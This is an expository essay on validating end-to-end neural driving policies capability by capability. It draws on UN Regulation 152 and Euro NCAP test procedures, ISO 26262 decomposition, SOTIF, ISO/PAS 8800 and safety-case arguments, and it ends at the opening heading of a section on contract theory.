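# Whether learned end-to-end systems can be validated one capability at a time

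## How driver-assistance functions are tested, and what one network changes

Driver-assistance functions control part of a car's motion while a person stays responsible for the driving. Adaptive cruise control holds a chosen speed and keeps a set distance to the vehicle ahead. Autonomous emergency braking applies the brakes when a collision is likely. Lane centring steers to keep the car between its lane markings. Carmakers developed these functions separately, and regulators and consumer programmes wrote separate tests for them.

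A newer kind of driving system has no such division. An end-to-end policy is one trained network, or a jointly trained set of networks, that turns sensor data into a driving path or control commands. The same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, control how the car follows other vehicles, brakes and steers. Testers can still send such a car down a track towards a dummy cyclist and record what happens. This tests one capability, which is something a system can do that people can describe and test by itself, such as yielding to a cyclist. It is unclear whether evidence gathered one capability at a time adds up to evidence that the whole car is safe, and whether that evidence still holds after the network is retrained.

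Verification checks a system against a written specification, for instance that a car travelling at 38 km/h stops before it touches the dummy. Validation gathers evidence that the system is safe and fit for its intended use, including in ways the specification left out. Both are done for a particular operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the makers intend the system to work. Much of the work follows two international standards, ISO 26262 for faults and ISO 21448 (known as SOTIF) for hazards that arise when nothing has broken. *Advancing Verification and Validation for ADAS and ADS* (Thorn, Knisley and Auchter, 2025) argues that traditional test methods work only in limited cases, at low levels of automation. It favours scenario-based testing, which divides a sample of traffic situations among simulation, test track and open road.

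### One function, from requirement to track

UN Regulation 152 covers emergency braking in passenger cars and light vans. It is a basis for type approval, an authority's certification that a vehicle, system or component meets the rules for sale. *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026), a consultation draft from the Australian Department of Infrastructure, reprints the regulation with its recent amendments and would make emergency braking compulsory on new models from November 2027. The regulation treats collisions with the rear of a car, with a pedestrian and with a bicycle separately.

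For the bicycle, the written requirement starts with a behaviour. When the system detects a likely collision with a bicycle crossing the road, it must warn the driver no later than the start of braking, and it must demand a deceleration of at least 5 m/s². It has to be active between 20 and 60 km/h at any load. A table then caps the speed at which the car may still hit the cyclist. For passenger cars the caps are these:

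| Car's speed (km/h) | Highest impact speed, fully loaded | Highest impact speed, driver only | Standard track test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0 | both loads |
| 38 | 0 | 0 | fully loaded |
| 40 | 10 | 0 | driver only |
| 45 | 25 | 25 | optional |
| 50 | 30 | 30 | optional |
| 55 | 35 | 35 | optional |
| 60 | 40 | 40 | both loads |

So a car that approaches at 60 km/h and strikes the dummy at 40 meets the requirement.

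The caps apply only on a flat, dry road, at or above freezing, in daylight of at least 2,000 lux with no sun blinding the sensors. The car must be travelling straight, and a single unobstructed cyclist must be crossing at a right angle at 10 to 15 km/h, with no other objects close by. Outside these conditions, the system may not switch itself off or change its control strategy unreasonably. The manufacturer must demonstrate this to the technical service, the approval authority's test body, which may add tests of its own.

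On the track, a soft dummy of an adult on a bicycle crosses the car's path at 15 km/h. The car drives straight towards the crossing point for at least two seconds, and the measured part of the run begins at least four seconds before the collision would occur, about 67 m away at 60 km/h. The testers time the dummy so that, if the car did not brake, the bicycle's crankshaft would meet the middle of the car's front to within 0.1 m. The driver then does nothing except make slight steering corrections. This is a closed-loop test, meaning that the system's actions change the sensor data it receives next. For example, once the car slows, the cyclist appears at a different distance and angle.

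The bicycle test combines three speeds with two loads, and the test body runs each of the six combinations twice. If one of the two runs fails, it may repeat that run once. Failures may not exceed 20 per cent of all bicycle runs, or 10 per cent of car and pedestrian runs. At the standard speeds, a car could therefore fail three bicycle runs, repeat each successfully, and pass with twelve good runs out of fifteen. The pedestrian test also has six combinations, with slightly higher middle speeds (40 km/h fully loaded and 42 km/h with only the driver), but a car may fail only one run out of thirteen, including the repeat. The manufacturer and the test body must trace the cause of every failure, and the manufacturer must document that the system performs reliably, since a dozen runs could hardly establish it. Simulation may replace some of the car and pedestrian runs, but not the bicycle runs.

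Euro NCAP, the European consumer programme for car safety, tests the same function over a wider range. Its rating is voluntary, as ETSC's *Euro NCAP* (2026) notes, whereas type approval is a condition of sale. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) covers cyclists who cross from either side, emerge from behind parked vehicles, ride across a junction as the car turns, or ride ahead in the same direction. For the cyclist ahead, the car approaches at 20 to 60 km/h in the braking tests and at 50 to 80 km/h in the warning tests, and the warning must come at least 1.7 seconds before impact. The manufacturer predicts a result for every combination of speed and impact position. Euro NCAP then randomly selects three combinations from the standard range and two from an extended one, and a laboratory checks those predictions on the track.

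Euro NCAP randomises part of its testing, partly to keep manufacturers from tuning cars to known test cases. In CarExpert's *Euro NCAP to stop automakers gaming crash tests with real world testing*, Euro NCAP's Michiel van Ratingen described three decades of "single point" test cases and called for a move away from them. The 2026 protocol therefore adds "robustness layers", which are small disturbances such as a cyclist who rides slightly faster or at a different heading. The laboratory applies only one layer, chosen at random, to each scenario. For rain, fog and low sun, Euro NCAP relies on data that manufacturers collect on real roads.

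### How testers keep the functions apart

Cruise control and emergency braking both use the brakes, so a tester scoring one needs a way to exclude the other. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026) counts braking as cruise control only if the deceleration is at most 5 m/s², with a small tolerance. A car approaches a stationary vehicle at speeds from 60 to 130 km/h and earns a full point at each speed where cruise control alone avoids the collision. It earns half a point if cruise control reduces the impact speed by more than 15 km/h before emergency braking intervenes.

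The steering test uses an S-shaped bend whose two curves have radii of 787 m and 374 m. The car drives through it at 60, 80, 100 and 130 km/h and scores a point for each speed at which it doesn't cross a lane marking. The protocol requires all other lane support systems to be off during the test "where possible." A separate document, Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Lane Departure Collisions Protocol* (2026), covers lane departure, a different function that corrects the car as it drifts out of its lane.

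These procedures rely on the fact that, in a conventional car, a tester can attribute a braking or steering command to a particular function and can often disable the neighbouring functions. But the isolation is far from complete. Cruise control stays on during the S-bend test. Steering assistance, where the car has it, holds the lane during the cruise-control tests, and one of those tests places the stationary vehicle inside the bend. Regulation 152 also addresses overlaps by letting a manufacturer suspend emergency braking while an automated driving function controls the car's speed, provided the car still avoids collisions at least as well as it would in manual driving. Established practice therefore includes some checks on combinations, where engineers could foresee that two functions would operate together.

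### Modular stacks and end-to-end policies

A modular stack has separate parts for perception, prediction, planning and control, connected by defined interfaces. Perception turns camera and radar data into lane lines and a list of objects. Prediction estimates where the objects will go. Planning chooses a path, and control converts it into steering, throttle and brake commands.

Lane keeping in such a car is a separate component. It takes the position and curvature of the lane lines and the car's speed and heading, and returns a steering request. Its interface specifies units, an update rate and error limits. A team maintains it and gives it version numbers. The team can test it outside the car on recorded lane lines, replace it without changing the emergency brake, or turn it off to see what the car does without it.

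In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) survey the alternatives and describe the drawbacks of dividing a driving system into modules. Engineers may tune a perception module for detection scores that have little to do with good planning. A prediction module may produce forecasts that the planner cannot use. Each interface between modules also discards information from the raw sensor data. End-to-end training is meant to address these problems by optimizing the whole system together for the quality of the final driving.

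PilotNet, an early end-to-end system from 2016, mapped the image from a front camera to a steering command by imitating human drivers. Later systems kept much more internal structure. UniAD, from 2023, has stages that detect and track objects, map lanes, forecast motion and estimate which space other road users will occupy, all of which feed a planner. VAD, from the same year, represents lanes and road users as sets of vectors. A person can read a lane map or an object forecast out of either system, so both superficially resemble a modular stack.

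Training is where they differ from one. A typical jointly trained system minimises a weighted sum of errors,

L(θ) = L_plan(θ) + λ₁ L_lanes(θ) + λ₂ L_objects(θ) + …,

where θ stands for all the weights, L_plan measures the error of the planned path, and each λ sets how much an intermediate task counts. The planning error flows back through the layers that draw the lane map and changes them. Lane mapping has its own term in the sum, but its weights settle wherever the total is low, and that may not be where the lane map is most accurate.

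A tester can inspect these readable outputs in the finished product only if they remain visible when the car drives. Guan and colleagues distinguish such interfaces from auxiliary tasks, which exist only during training. The survey also warns of shortcut learning, in which a jointly trained model relies on the car's own motion or the route signal and underuses what the cameras show. Such a system could draw a correct lane map but choose a path that hardly depends on it. Checking the map would then reveal little about the steering unless the tester also altered the map and recorded whether the path changed.

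Much of the published evidence on these systems is also weaker than a track test. Guan and colleagues class the results for UniAD and VAD as mainly open-loop, meaning that researchers compared the planned path with the path a human driver took in a recording. The recording does not respond to the system's plan, so the comparison cannot show how the car would recover from its own mistakes. In a closed loop, where the system controls the car, small errors lead it into situations that are rare in its training data, where further errors are more likely.

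Both architectures are on the road in 2026. Tesla's release notes for version 12 of its supervised driving system, from early 2024, described a single end-to-end network replacing hand-written code for city streets, and the system has since obtained European approval. The rules and ratings for ordinary new cars are still based on separate emergency braking, cruise control and lane support. It is hard to tell how the rest of the market divides, because carmakers publish little about their software. Guan and colleagues excluded proprietary systems from their survey where there was too little technical detail to compare them. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a production system's stages were trained jointly or merely connected.

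An end-to-end policy can be written as a function π_θ that turns recent sensor data into a path. To say that it keeps its lane means that, over some set of scenes, the path stays between the lines. No particular group of weights need correspond to this behaviour. A team can own the lane-keeping test set, but the weights that produce lane keeping also make the car steer around cyclists and stop at red lights, and the team cannot simply turn off one of these behaviours while leaving the others running. Guan and colleagues suggest that the useful design decision is where to place the interfaces that must stay stable for safety, debugging and evaluation. An end-to-end system with a well-chosen interface may be easier to check than a nominally modular one whose parts adapt to each other in training.

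### Three questions inside the title question

Any car can be physically tested on a single capability, for example by having a dummy cyclist cross in front of it, but it is harder to say what the result describes. The 5 m/s² ceiling separates cruise control from emergency braking because conventional cars have two functions with different jobs. If one network produces both gentle and hard braking, the ceiling sorts its outputs by strength, and the score describes the whole policy in scenes that call for one behaviour.

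Even if each function passes its own tests, engineers still need a reason to believe that the functions work together. With a modular stack, they can argue from the design that two functions exchange only certain signals, and that a specific piece of code decides which command takes priority when both request braking. The argument may be wrong, but other people can inspect it. A single network's architecture doesn't show that lane keeping works as well with a cyclist at the roadside as on an empty road, so that claim needs other evidence.

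Persistence is whether a pass still holds after the network is retrained. Under Regulation 152, a manufacturer must notify the authority of every modification to the vehicle type, and the authority either extends the approval or requires further tests. A type is defined by features that "significantly influence" the performance of the braking system. If the system is a stack of separate parts, the manufacturer can often settle the matter by pointing out that the braking software has not changed. Retraining an end-to-end network removes that argument. If new cyclist data shift the weights by a small amount Δθ, the path in any scene shifts by roughly (∂π/∂θ)·Δθ, and nothing in the expression confines the shift to scenes with cyclists. The shift may be negligible elsewhere, but someone has to check, and the cheapest way may be to rerun the old tests.

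### A lane, a cyclist and a journey

A car passing a cyclist is a simple example that raises all three questions. The car must stay in its lane, leave the cyclist 1.5 m of space (as several countries' traffic laws require), and make progress towards its destination. Suppose the lane is 3.5 m wide, the car is 1.9 m wide, and the cyclist takes up the 0.8 m nearest the kerb.

Each demand is easy to test alone. Engineers can check lane keeping on an empty road with clear markings, passing distance on a road wide enough for the car to move over, and progress by timing a journey on a route without cyclists. A competent system passes all three tests. But in the 3.5 m lane, a car that leaves the full 1.5 m to a cyclist needs 4.2 m of road measured from the kerb, so it crosses the line by 0.7 m. Otherwise it stays behind the cyclist or passes too closely. Which of these is acceptable depends on oncoming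 traffic, the type of line and how long the cyclist stays ahead, and none of the three tests includes these conditions.

The closest existing test is Euro NCAP's check of cruise control behind a cyclist. The cyclist rides at 20 km/h, in line with the car's kerbside edge, and the car approaches at 60 to 90 km/h. The car earns a full point for reducing the impact speed by more than 30 km/h, and half a point for more than 15 km/h. The manufacturer may also have the car steer around the cyclist once the car has slowed by about 15 km/h, but the protocol sets no minimum passing distance.

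## What the safety standards require before a task is divided

Safety engineers were dividing up cars' safety requirements long before a single network could drive a car. ISO 26262, the standard for faults, allows two ways of doing this and sets conditions on each. ISO 21448 and several newer documents add further requirements. These documents record what the profession accepts as a sound safety argument. They contain no measurements of how neural networks behave, so they can establish what a safety argument built on separate capabilities would need, but not whether a particular network meets that need.

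### From an item to a safety goal

Work under ISO 26262 begins by defining the item, which is the system the engineers will analyse. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) quotes the standard's definition of an item as a system or combination of systems that "implements a function or part of a function at the vehicle level." For lane centring, the item definition states what the function does, its input and output signals, and the other systems it relies on. The paper's example is a perception network that takes in camera images and passes a list of objects, or a labelled image, to a planning module outside the item. An end-to-end policy has no such handover, so the natural item is the whole driving function, which the standard's definition allows because it doesn't limit an item's size.

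The hazard analysis and risk assessment comes next. Suppose lane centring could malfunction and steer the car towards oncoming traffic at 90 km/h. The engineers grade this event by how badly it could hurt people (S1 to S3), how often the car is in such a situation (E1 to E4), and how hard it would be for the driver or others to avert the harm (C1 to C3). *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund et al., 2019) explains that these three factors together determine the automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL. The standard's table is equivalent to adding the three class numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest level; 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower is QM, for quality management, and needs only the manufacturer's normal process. The steering hazard, graded S3, E4 and C3, is ASIL D. If most drivers could hold the car in its lane, controllability would improve to C2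 and the hazard would drop to ASIL C.

For each hazard, the engineers write a safety goal, such as "the car must not steer out of its lane unless the driver requests it," and give it the hazard's ASIL. They refine the goal into functional, then technical, and finally hardware and software requirements, which inherit the ASIL. The principle for software, as Salay and Czarnecki (2018) summarise it in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, is that enough rigour in development reduces the remaining risk to an acceptable level. The standard therefore lists methods, 83 by their count, instead of setting a permitted error rate for software. How strongly it recommends each method depends on the ASIL.

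The engineers thus work out what could go wrong with the car before they assign responsibility to its parts. Choosing a list of capabilities because each is easy to test would skip that step. The engineers must also consider how each item interacts with the others in the car. The scope of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018) covers malfunctions of safety-related systems "including interaction of these systems."

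### One requirement, two redundant elements

ASIL decomposition lets engineers meet a strict requirement with two less strictly developed elements, provided each could achieve the safety goal by itself. For example, the goal that a car must not brake hard when its path is clear might be rated level D. In one design, a camera channel and a radar channel each detect obstacles, and a small piece of logic passes on the brake request only if both have detected one. Either channel prevents the false braking if it works correctly, so the two requirements are redundant and the engineers may develop each channel to level B. They write this as B(D), with the original level in brackets.

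A table from No Magic, a maker of modelling tools, also lists C(D) with A(D), and D(D) with QM(D). If A to D count as 1 to 4 and QM as 0, the parts always add up to the original level. The logic that compares the channels stays at level D because nothing backs it up. The audits and reviews that confirm the safety work also stay at the level of the goal, and the reduction doesn't apply to the targets for random hardware failures.

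The redundancy applies only to this goal. The same arrangement makes missed braking more likely, because either channel can block a stop the car needs. A second goal, that the car must brake for a real obstacle, requires its own analysis.

The scheme depends on the channels failing independently, and engineers test that with a dependent-failure analysis. The glossary in Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262* defines two failures as dependent if the probability that both happen is not the product of their separate probabilities. Suppose each channel reports a phantom obstacle in one doubtful scene out of 1,000. If the errors are independent, both channels are wrong in one scene out of a million. If a tenth of each channel's errors come from a cause that affects both, they are wrong together in about one scene out of 10,000, a hundred times as often.

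The analysts look for two kinds of failure. In a common cause failure, a single event or root cause disables both elements directly, for example when the camera and radar channels lose a shared power supply. In a cascading failure, one element's failure causes the other to fail, for example when the camera channel floods a shared data bus and blocks the radar's messages. The analysts check everything the channels share, such as the processor, clock, compiler, software libraries and calibration data, and either remove each dependency or show that the design controls it. If they can't show sufficient independence, both requirements revert to the original ASIL, according to *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019).

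### Different functions on one computer

Freedom from interference concerns elements that do different jobs. The functional-safety consultancy exida acknowledges that the standard's terms for independence and interference "can be a little confusing". ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* (2018) covers them in separate clauses on decomposition, the coexistence of elements and dependent failures.

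Suppose lane centring, at level B, shares a processor with the QM software that displays the parking camera's image. Neither can perform the other's function, so there is nothing to decompose. The engineers need to show only that a failure in the parking display cannot cascade into lane centring and cause it to violate a safety requirement. *A question about ISO26262* (Haworth, 2017) quotes the standard's first-edition definition of freedom from interference, which is based on the absence of such cascading failures.

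TASKING's *Freedom From Memory Interference* (2021) lists three routes for interference that the standard recognises: timing and execution, memory, and the exchange of information. The parking display could run too long and leave lane centring without processor time, overwrite the stored position of a lane line, or send a corrupted message that lane centring accepts as real. Engineers can block these routes with fixed time slots and a watchdog timer, hardware that restricts each program to its own memory, and checksums on messages. Chipmakers sell processors built for this purpose. Texas Instruments describes one family in which a small safety processor has its own voltage, clock and reset, so it keeps running if the main part of the chip crashes.

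If the engineers succeed, the parking display can stay at QM. Otherwise they have to develop all the software on that processor to level B. Electronic Design's *Protect Software Components From Interference In ISO 26262 Systems* points out that a violation can also occur between two components of the same level, or when a stricter component disturbs a less strict one.

Decomposition requires independence, which is a stricter condition than freedom from interference. If the shared processor loses power, lane centring and the parking display both stop, but they can still be free from interference because neither caused the other to fail. The camera and radar channels in the braking example, however, would not be independent if one power cut could disable both.

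### Lane keeping and cyclists in the same weights

A list of capabilities divides the driving task into different jobs, so decomposition, which assigns one job twice, does not apply to it. For example, an end-to-end policy's abilities to keep its lane and to yield to cyclists are not redundant, because a car that yields perfectly to cyclists can still drift into oncoming traffic.

A team could try to build redundancy into the network by giving it two outputs that both judge whether the road ahead is clear, but those outputs would share cameras, layers and training data. An error in the shared layers would reach both outputs. This is a common cause failure as the standard defines it, so each output would need the full ASIL.

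Freedom from interference is meant for elements with different jobs, so it looks like the better fit, but it applies between elements, and Part 1 defines a component as an element that is "logically or technically separable." Lane keeping in an end-to-end policy has no memory region or time slot of its own. Memory protection can stop the rest of the car's software from altering the weights, but it can't separate lane keeping from handling cyclists when both depend on the same weights.

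So two capabilities that share all their weights can meet neither condition. The engineers can't use ISO 26262's permission to treat the two separately, and have to develop the network as one element at the highest ASIL among its requirements. The capabilities may still not disturb each other, and the car may still be safe. Some networks share only a trunk and have a separate output layer for each task. Retraining only the cyclist layer would leave the lane output exactly as it was, but an error in the trunk would still affect both.

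The standard's definition of failure also fits learned systems poorly. The first edition, as Haworth quotes it, defined failure as the "termination of the ability of an element to perform a function." If extra training on cyclists makes lane keeping slightly worse, no ability has terminated, because the processor still computes exactly what the new weights prescribe. An analysis that looks for one broken part breaking another would find nothing, even though the car drives worse than before.

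Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* that a network can provide the required independence internally. They propose a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, with a separate encoder for each type of sensor. The encoders map their inputs to a shared internal space, and decoders turn points in that space into outputs such as object boxes or driving commands. If the camera degrades, the lidar encoder should still supply enough information to drive. They compare this design with redundant subsystems under ASIL decomposition.

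The comparison is weak on independence, which matters most. Everything passes through Z, and Kirchner and colleagues report no experiments and leave the verification of independence to future work. In the implementation they outline, the system projects lidar points onto the camera image and processes both with a single vision transformer, so those two sensors do not even have separate encoders. The proposed separation is also between sensors, so even if it worked, it would not separate lane keeping from yielding.

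### Hazards with nothing broken

When a camera loses a lane line in low sun, the hazard falls under ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It isn't a failure in the sense of ISO 26262, whose Part 9 explicitly excludes the nominal performance of systems. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) describes the SOTIF causal chain. A functional insufficiency is a weakness in the system, such as a sign detector that small changes to an image can mislead. A triggering condition is a circumstance that activates the weakness, such as a sticker on a stop sign. The detector misses the sign, which is an output insufficiency, and the car may then drive through the junction, which is hazardous behaviour.

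Many errors never change what the car does. If the network mistakes an unfamiliar stop sign for a different sign that also requires stopping, the car still stops. A component's score in isolation can therefore overstate or understate how safe the car is.

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. With a car passing a cyclist, the four areas might contain the following:

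| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A wide, empty road, where tests show that the car leaves enough space | Low sun that hides the lane line, which the team has recorded and is working on |
| **Unknown** | A cyclist towing a trailer, which nobody considered but the car handles well | A cyclist who swerves around a drain where the lane narrows, which nobody considered and the car handles badly |

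Engineers deal with known hazards by improving the system or by restricting its operational design domain. They search for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and driving on real roads, but can never find them all. Abrecht and colleagues note that the standard therefore requires developers to validate that the risk remaining from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and to keep monitoring the system in use. Their example of something new on the roads is the electric scooter. Many datasets contain no electric scooters, so a detector trained on those datasets would generally classify the rider as a pedestrian.

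For known hazards, a team can do much of this work one capability at a time. It can list what degrades lane keeping (worn paint, snow, low sun, roadworks) and what degrades cyclist detection (darkness, parked vans, unusual bicycles), then test the system under the conditions on each list. This is useful even for an end-to-end policy.

The labels in the table, however, describe a whole car in a scenario. Separate tests of lane keeping and passing distance would both miss the hazard of the cyclist in the 3.5 m lane. A team that searches for hazards one capability at a time keeps the other demands easy, so it may record a scenario as known and harmless when the combined demands make it dangerous.

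Testing ten capabilities separately, with 20 triggering conditions each, takes 200 cases. Testing every pair of capabilities, with one condition for each, takes 45 × 400 = 18,000. Engineers can rule out many of these pairs from the design of a modular stack, but not from the design of a single network.

End-to-end driving also leaves fewer intermediate steps for an engineer to inspect. Abrecht and colleagues restrict their analysis to perception networks without a feedback loop, where an engineer can see that the detector missed a stop sign. If the network's only output is a path, the first visible error is a bad path. The engineer can record that the car ran the stop sign in one scene, but will find it harder to tell which weakness was responsible, and so which other scenes might trigger it.

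### Early attempts to apply ISO 26262 to neural networks

In 2018, Salay and Czarnecki assessed whether each process requirement in Part 6 of ISO 26262, the volume on software, could apply to machine learning. They identified two obstacles. The first is the lack of a specification. Nobody can write complete rules for what a pedestrian looks like, for example, and a set of training examples can't replace them because a specification also covers cases that no one has collected. The second is that people can't read a neural network as they read source code, which rules out inspections and walkthroughs.

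To measure the effect, they scored the standard's verification and testing methods. For each ASIL a, they computed

S(a) = Σ C(m)·R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a),

where the sums run over the methods m. C(m) is 1 if the method still works under the given obstacle and 0 if it doesn't, and R(m, a) is 1 for a recommended method and 2 for a highly recommended one. Averaged over the four levels, the results were:

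| Condition | Verification methods that survive | Testing methods that survive |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, readable implementation | 50% | 52% |
| Specification, unreadable implementation | 26% | 97% |

An end-to-end driving policy has both problems. A method that works despite both must also work despite each one alone, so by the same scoring at most 26 per cent of the verification methods and 52 per cent of the testing methods would remain. These figures rest on two researchers' judgements about which methods apply, and they count recommendations without measuring how much safety each method provides.

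The second row of the table partly supports testing by capability. Unreadable weights hardly affect testing against a precise requirement, such as the impact speeds in UN Regulation 152. They mostly hinder verification, including the inspections that engineers would use to check whether one function can affect another.

Borg and colleagues studied the question in SMILE, a project that brought together a Swedish research institute and companies including Volvo Cars and the truck maker AB Volvo. They held monthly workshops with automotive experts on neural networks for perception while reviewing the research literature, starting from 14 papers and following citations in both directions through four rounds. They then checked their findings with a questionnaire to practitioners outside the project. They concluded that ISO 26262 "largely contravenes the nature of DNNs", meaning deep neural networks.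 Code review and exhaustive coverage testing, for example, don't carry over to a network with millions of weights. They recommended simulated tests of the complete system and "safety cages", an early form of guard.

Borg and colleagues describe their workshops as highly relevant to industry but hard to replicate. The results show what Swedish practitioners found unworkable at the time, when perception networks still fed a conventional planner. Much of the practitioners' complaint concerned a standard written for source code, and later documents have addressed that part.

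### What the newer standards add

ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, is the first of these documents written specifically for AI in road vehicles. The final draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) extends ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions of an AI system and ISO 21448 to cover its insufficiencies. It defines a separate lifecycle for datasets, from requirements through verification to maintenance. It also has sections on validating, approving and deploying a system again after retraining, and an annex describes the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning. Developers now have requirements on data, training and measured performance in place of rules for source code.

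The standard doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. Its introduction states that AI is too varied, and changes too fast, for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. Developers must instead construct an argument for their own project. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the sources from which they derive the AI system's requirements: the functional requirements, the safety requirements that engineers have assigned to the AI system, a definition of its input space, desired safety properties, safety analyses, and insufficiencies found in operation. The paper's example is a module that detects whether a car is still inside its permitted area.

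With a module like that, or the battery-charge estimator in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), engineers can break down vehicle-level requirements and give the network a narrow share of them. They do this before ISO/PAS 8800 applies, because hazard analysis is outside its scope. In *What's Really Different with AI?*, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) criticise the document for presupposing a completed analysis of the whole vehicle without giving a method for connecting the results to an AI model's performance figures. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) raises the same objection for Level 3 systems, which drive themselves under some conditions but can call on the driver to take over. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already converted the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the AI component, but there is no established way to do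 that for Level 3.

An end-to-end policy that does the whole driving task has to meet nearly the whole vehicle-level requirement, so there is little to break down. Its developers don't have to convert vehicle risk into an error rate for a pedestrian detector, but they also have no smaller requirements to test unless they write some for individual capabilities. If they do, they need their own reason to believe that those capabilities together cover the task. ISO/PAS 8800 has an annex on identifying software units inside systems based on neural networks. But a unit is a piece of the implementation, and marking off a group of layers as one doesn't isolate a behaviour that depends on all the network's layers.

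Nolte and colleagues also warn against blaming machine learning for everything. Any automated car has to operate in a world that its developers can't fully describe, and a modular stack of hand-written code would also meet unforeseen combinations. The problems they consider specific to AI are the models' opacity, sensitivity to small changes in input, and dependence on data. This weakens any claim that separate testing was sufficient for conventional automated driving and became insufficient only with end-to-end networks.

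ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification from 2025, covers automated driving at Levels 3 and 4, where the system drives without constant supervision. It combines ISO 26262 and SOTIF in one framework for the whole vehicle, and one of its annexes applies ISO/PAS 8800 to driving systems. It also covers monitoring, incidents, changes and updates after the car is sold.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a developer to present a structured safety argument and lists topics the argument must address, but does not prescribe a particular design. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, used it as guidance for driverless freight trains. From the performance data they had, they concluded that a single learned detector could not reach the hazard rate required by the railway's integrity level. They proposed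 two stochastically independent detectors, with a voter that reports an obstacle if either one does. This design adds redundancy within one capability, obstacle detection, and again depends on evidence that the detectors are independent.

ISO 26262 is still in its second edition, from 2018. UL Solutions, a testing and certification company, expects the third edition to adapt Part 6 to machine learning and align it with the newer documents. Omnex (2026), a consultancy, expects publication in the second quarter of 2028. A separate technical report will show how to apply ISO/PAS 8800 to automotive cases, but DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* lists the project's start date as June 2026.

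### Safety cases and the argument for an end-to-end car

ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 call for a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The top claim, such as "this car is acceptably safe in this city," rests on narrower claims, which rest on test results, analyses or records. Assurance 2.0, a method from the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, adds two elements that matter for separate testing. A side claim is a statement of why the narrower claims are enough to support the broader one. A defeater is a specific reason a claim or a step in the argument might be wrong, which the developers must either refute or openly accept as a remaining risk.

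The cyclist example shows how these work. Let C be the claim that the car passes cyclists safely and makes reasonable progress. A developer might support it with C₁ (the car keeps its lane), C₂ (it leaves cyclists 1.5 m) and C₃ (it completes journeys on time), each tested separately. The argument then has the form

C₁ ∧ C₂ ∧ C₃ ∧ W ⇒ C,

where W is the side claim that the three capabilities still work when the car needs them together, and that nothing else is required. Passing the three tests supports C₁, C₂ and C₃ but supplies no evidence for W. The 3.5 m lane is a defeater for W, since the three demands conflict there. To answer it, the developer could specify which demand takes priority and test the car in narrow lanes. Retraining brings another defeater: the tests may describe weights that are no longer in the car. Contract theory, the subject of the next section, states precise conditions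 under which an inference of this kind holds.

*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to an actual end-to-end system. The paper is by researchers at the University of Warwick and an engineer at Wayve, a British company whose AV2.0 uses a single network for all driving tasks. The framework divides the top claim three times.

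The safety argument first replaces the claim "the vehicle is acceptably safe" with "the vehicle meets all its requirements", supported by a side claim that the requirements are complete and correct. It then splits into three phases: requirements engineering, verification and validation, and the period after deployment. The phases divide into fifteen lifecycle stages, such as test planning, test execution and incident handling. Each stage divides by six factors borrowed from manufacturing quality control: man (the people involved), machine (tools), method, material (datasets, requirements and results), environment (the organisation and its policies) and measurement. Measurement means checking the evidence for the other five, which makes ten subcases per stage and at least 150 in all.

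None of the three levels is divided by driving capability, so there is no branch for lane keeping, cyclists or emergency braking. The requirements come closest to such a division. They include a definition of the car's behaviour, and one quality criterion is that each requirement should express a single need or capability. Testers then write scenarios and pass criteria from those requirements. Capabilities can therefore organise the tests, but the framework doesn't base the vehicle's safety on a list of separately proven capabilities.

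This may be a deliberate response to end-to-end driving or just a habit of process engineering, and Chen and colleagues don't discuss the alternative. They describe their subclaims as mutually exclusive. That is plausible for work such as test planning and incident handling, which different people do at different times, but much less plausible for two behaviours produced by the same weights. Their division moves the problem of interactions into the side claim that the requirements are complete. If nobody wrote a requirement for a cyclist in a narrow lane, all 150 subcases could hold and the car could still pass too closely.

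The worked examples from AV2.0 also concern the process. The evidence about the testers is their résumés, checked against criteria for qualifications and experience. The evidence about the requirements consists of review reports, audits and a dataset quality score. Chen and colleagues present no driving results, and acknowledge that qualitative measures like these can't support the more complex evidence. Their study shows how a company might organise a safety case for an end-to-end car, but doesn't establish whether AV2.0 is safe.

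The framework handles retraining under change management, one of the stages after deployment. The developers assess the impact of a change, run regression tests, verify and validate the system again, and update the safety case. In the published AV2.0 example, the evidence for this stage is documented procedures and audit reports on them. The example doesn't specify which of the old driving tests the developers must repeat after the weights change.

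## What contract theory proves about separate guarantees

The safety argument for passing a cyclist depended on a side claim, W, that the separately tested capabilities still work when the car needs them together and that the list of capabilities is complete. Contract theory, a mathematical method for specifying systems part by part, lets us state exactly when such an argument is valid. Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues set out the theory's general form in *Contracts for System Design* (2018). They had in mind carmakers and suppliers, who build the parts of one vehicle separately and may discover only at integration that one part relies on something another doesn't provide.

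### Assumptions, guarantees and refinement

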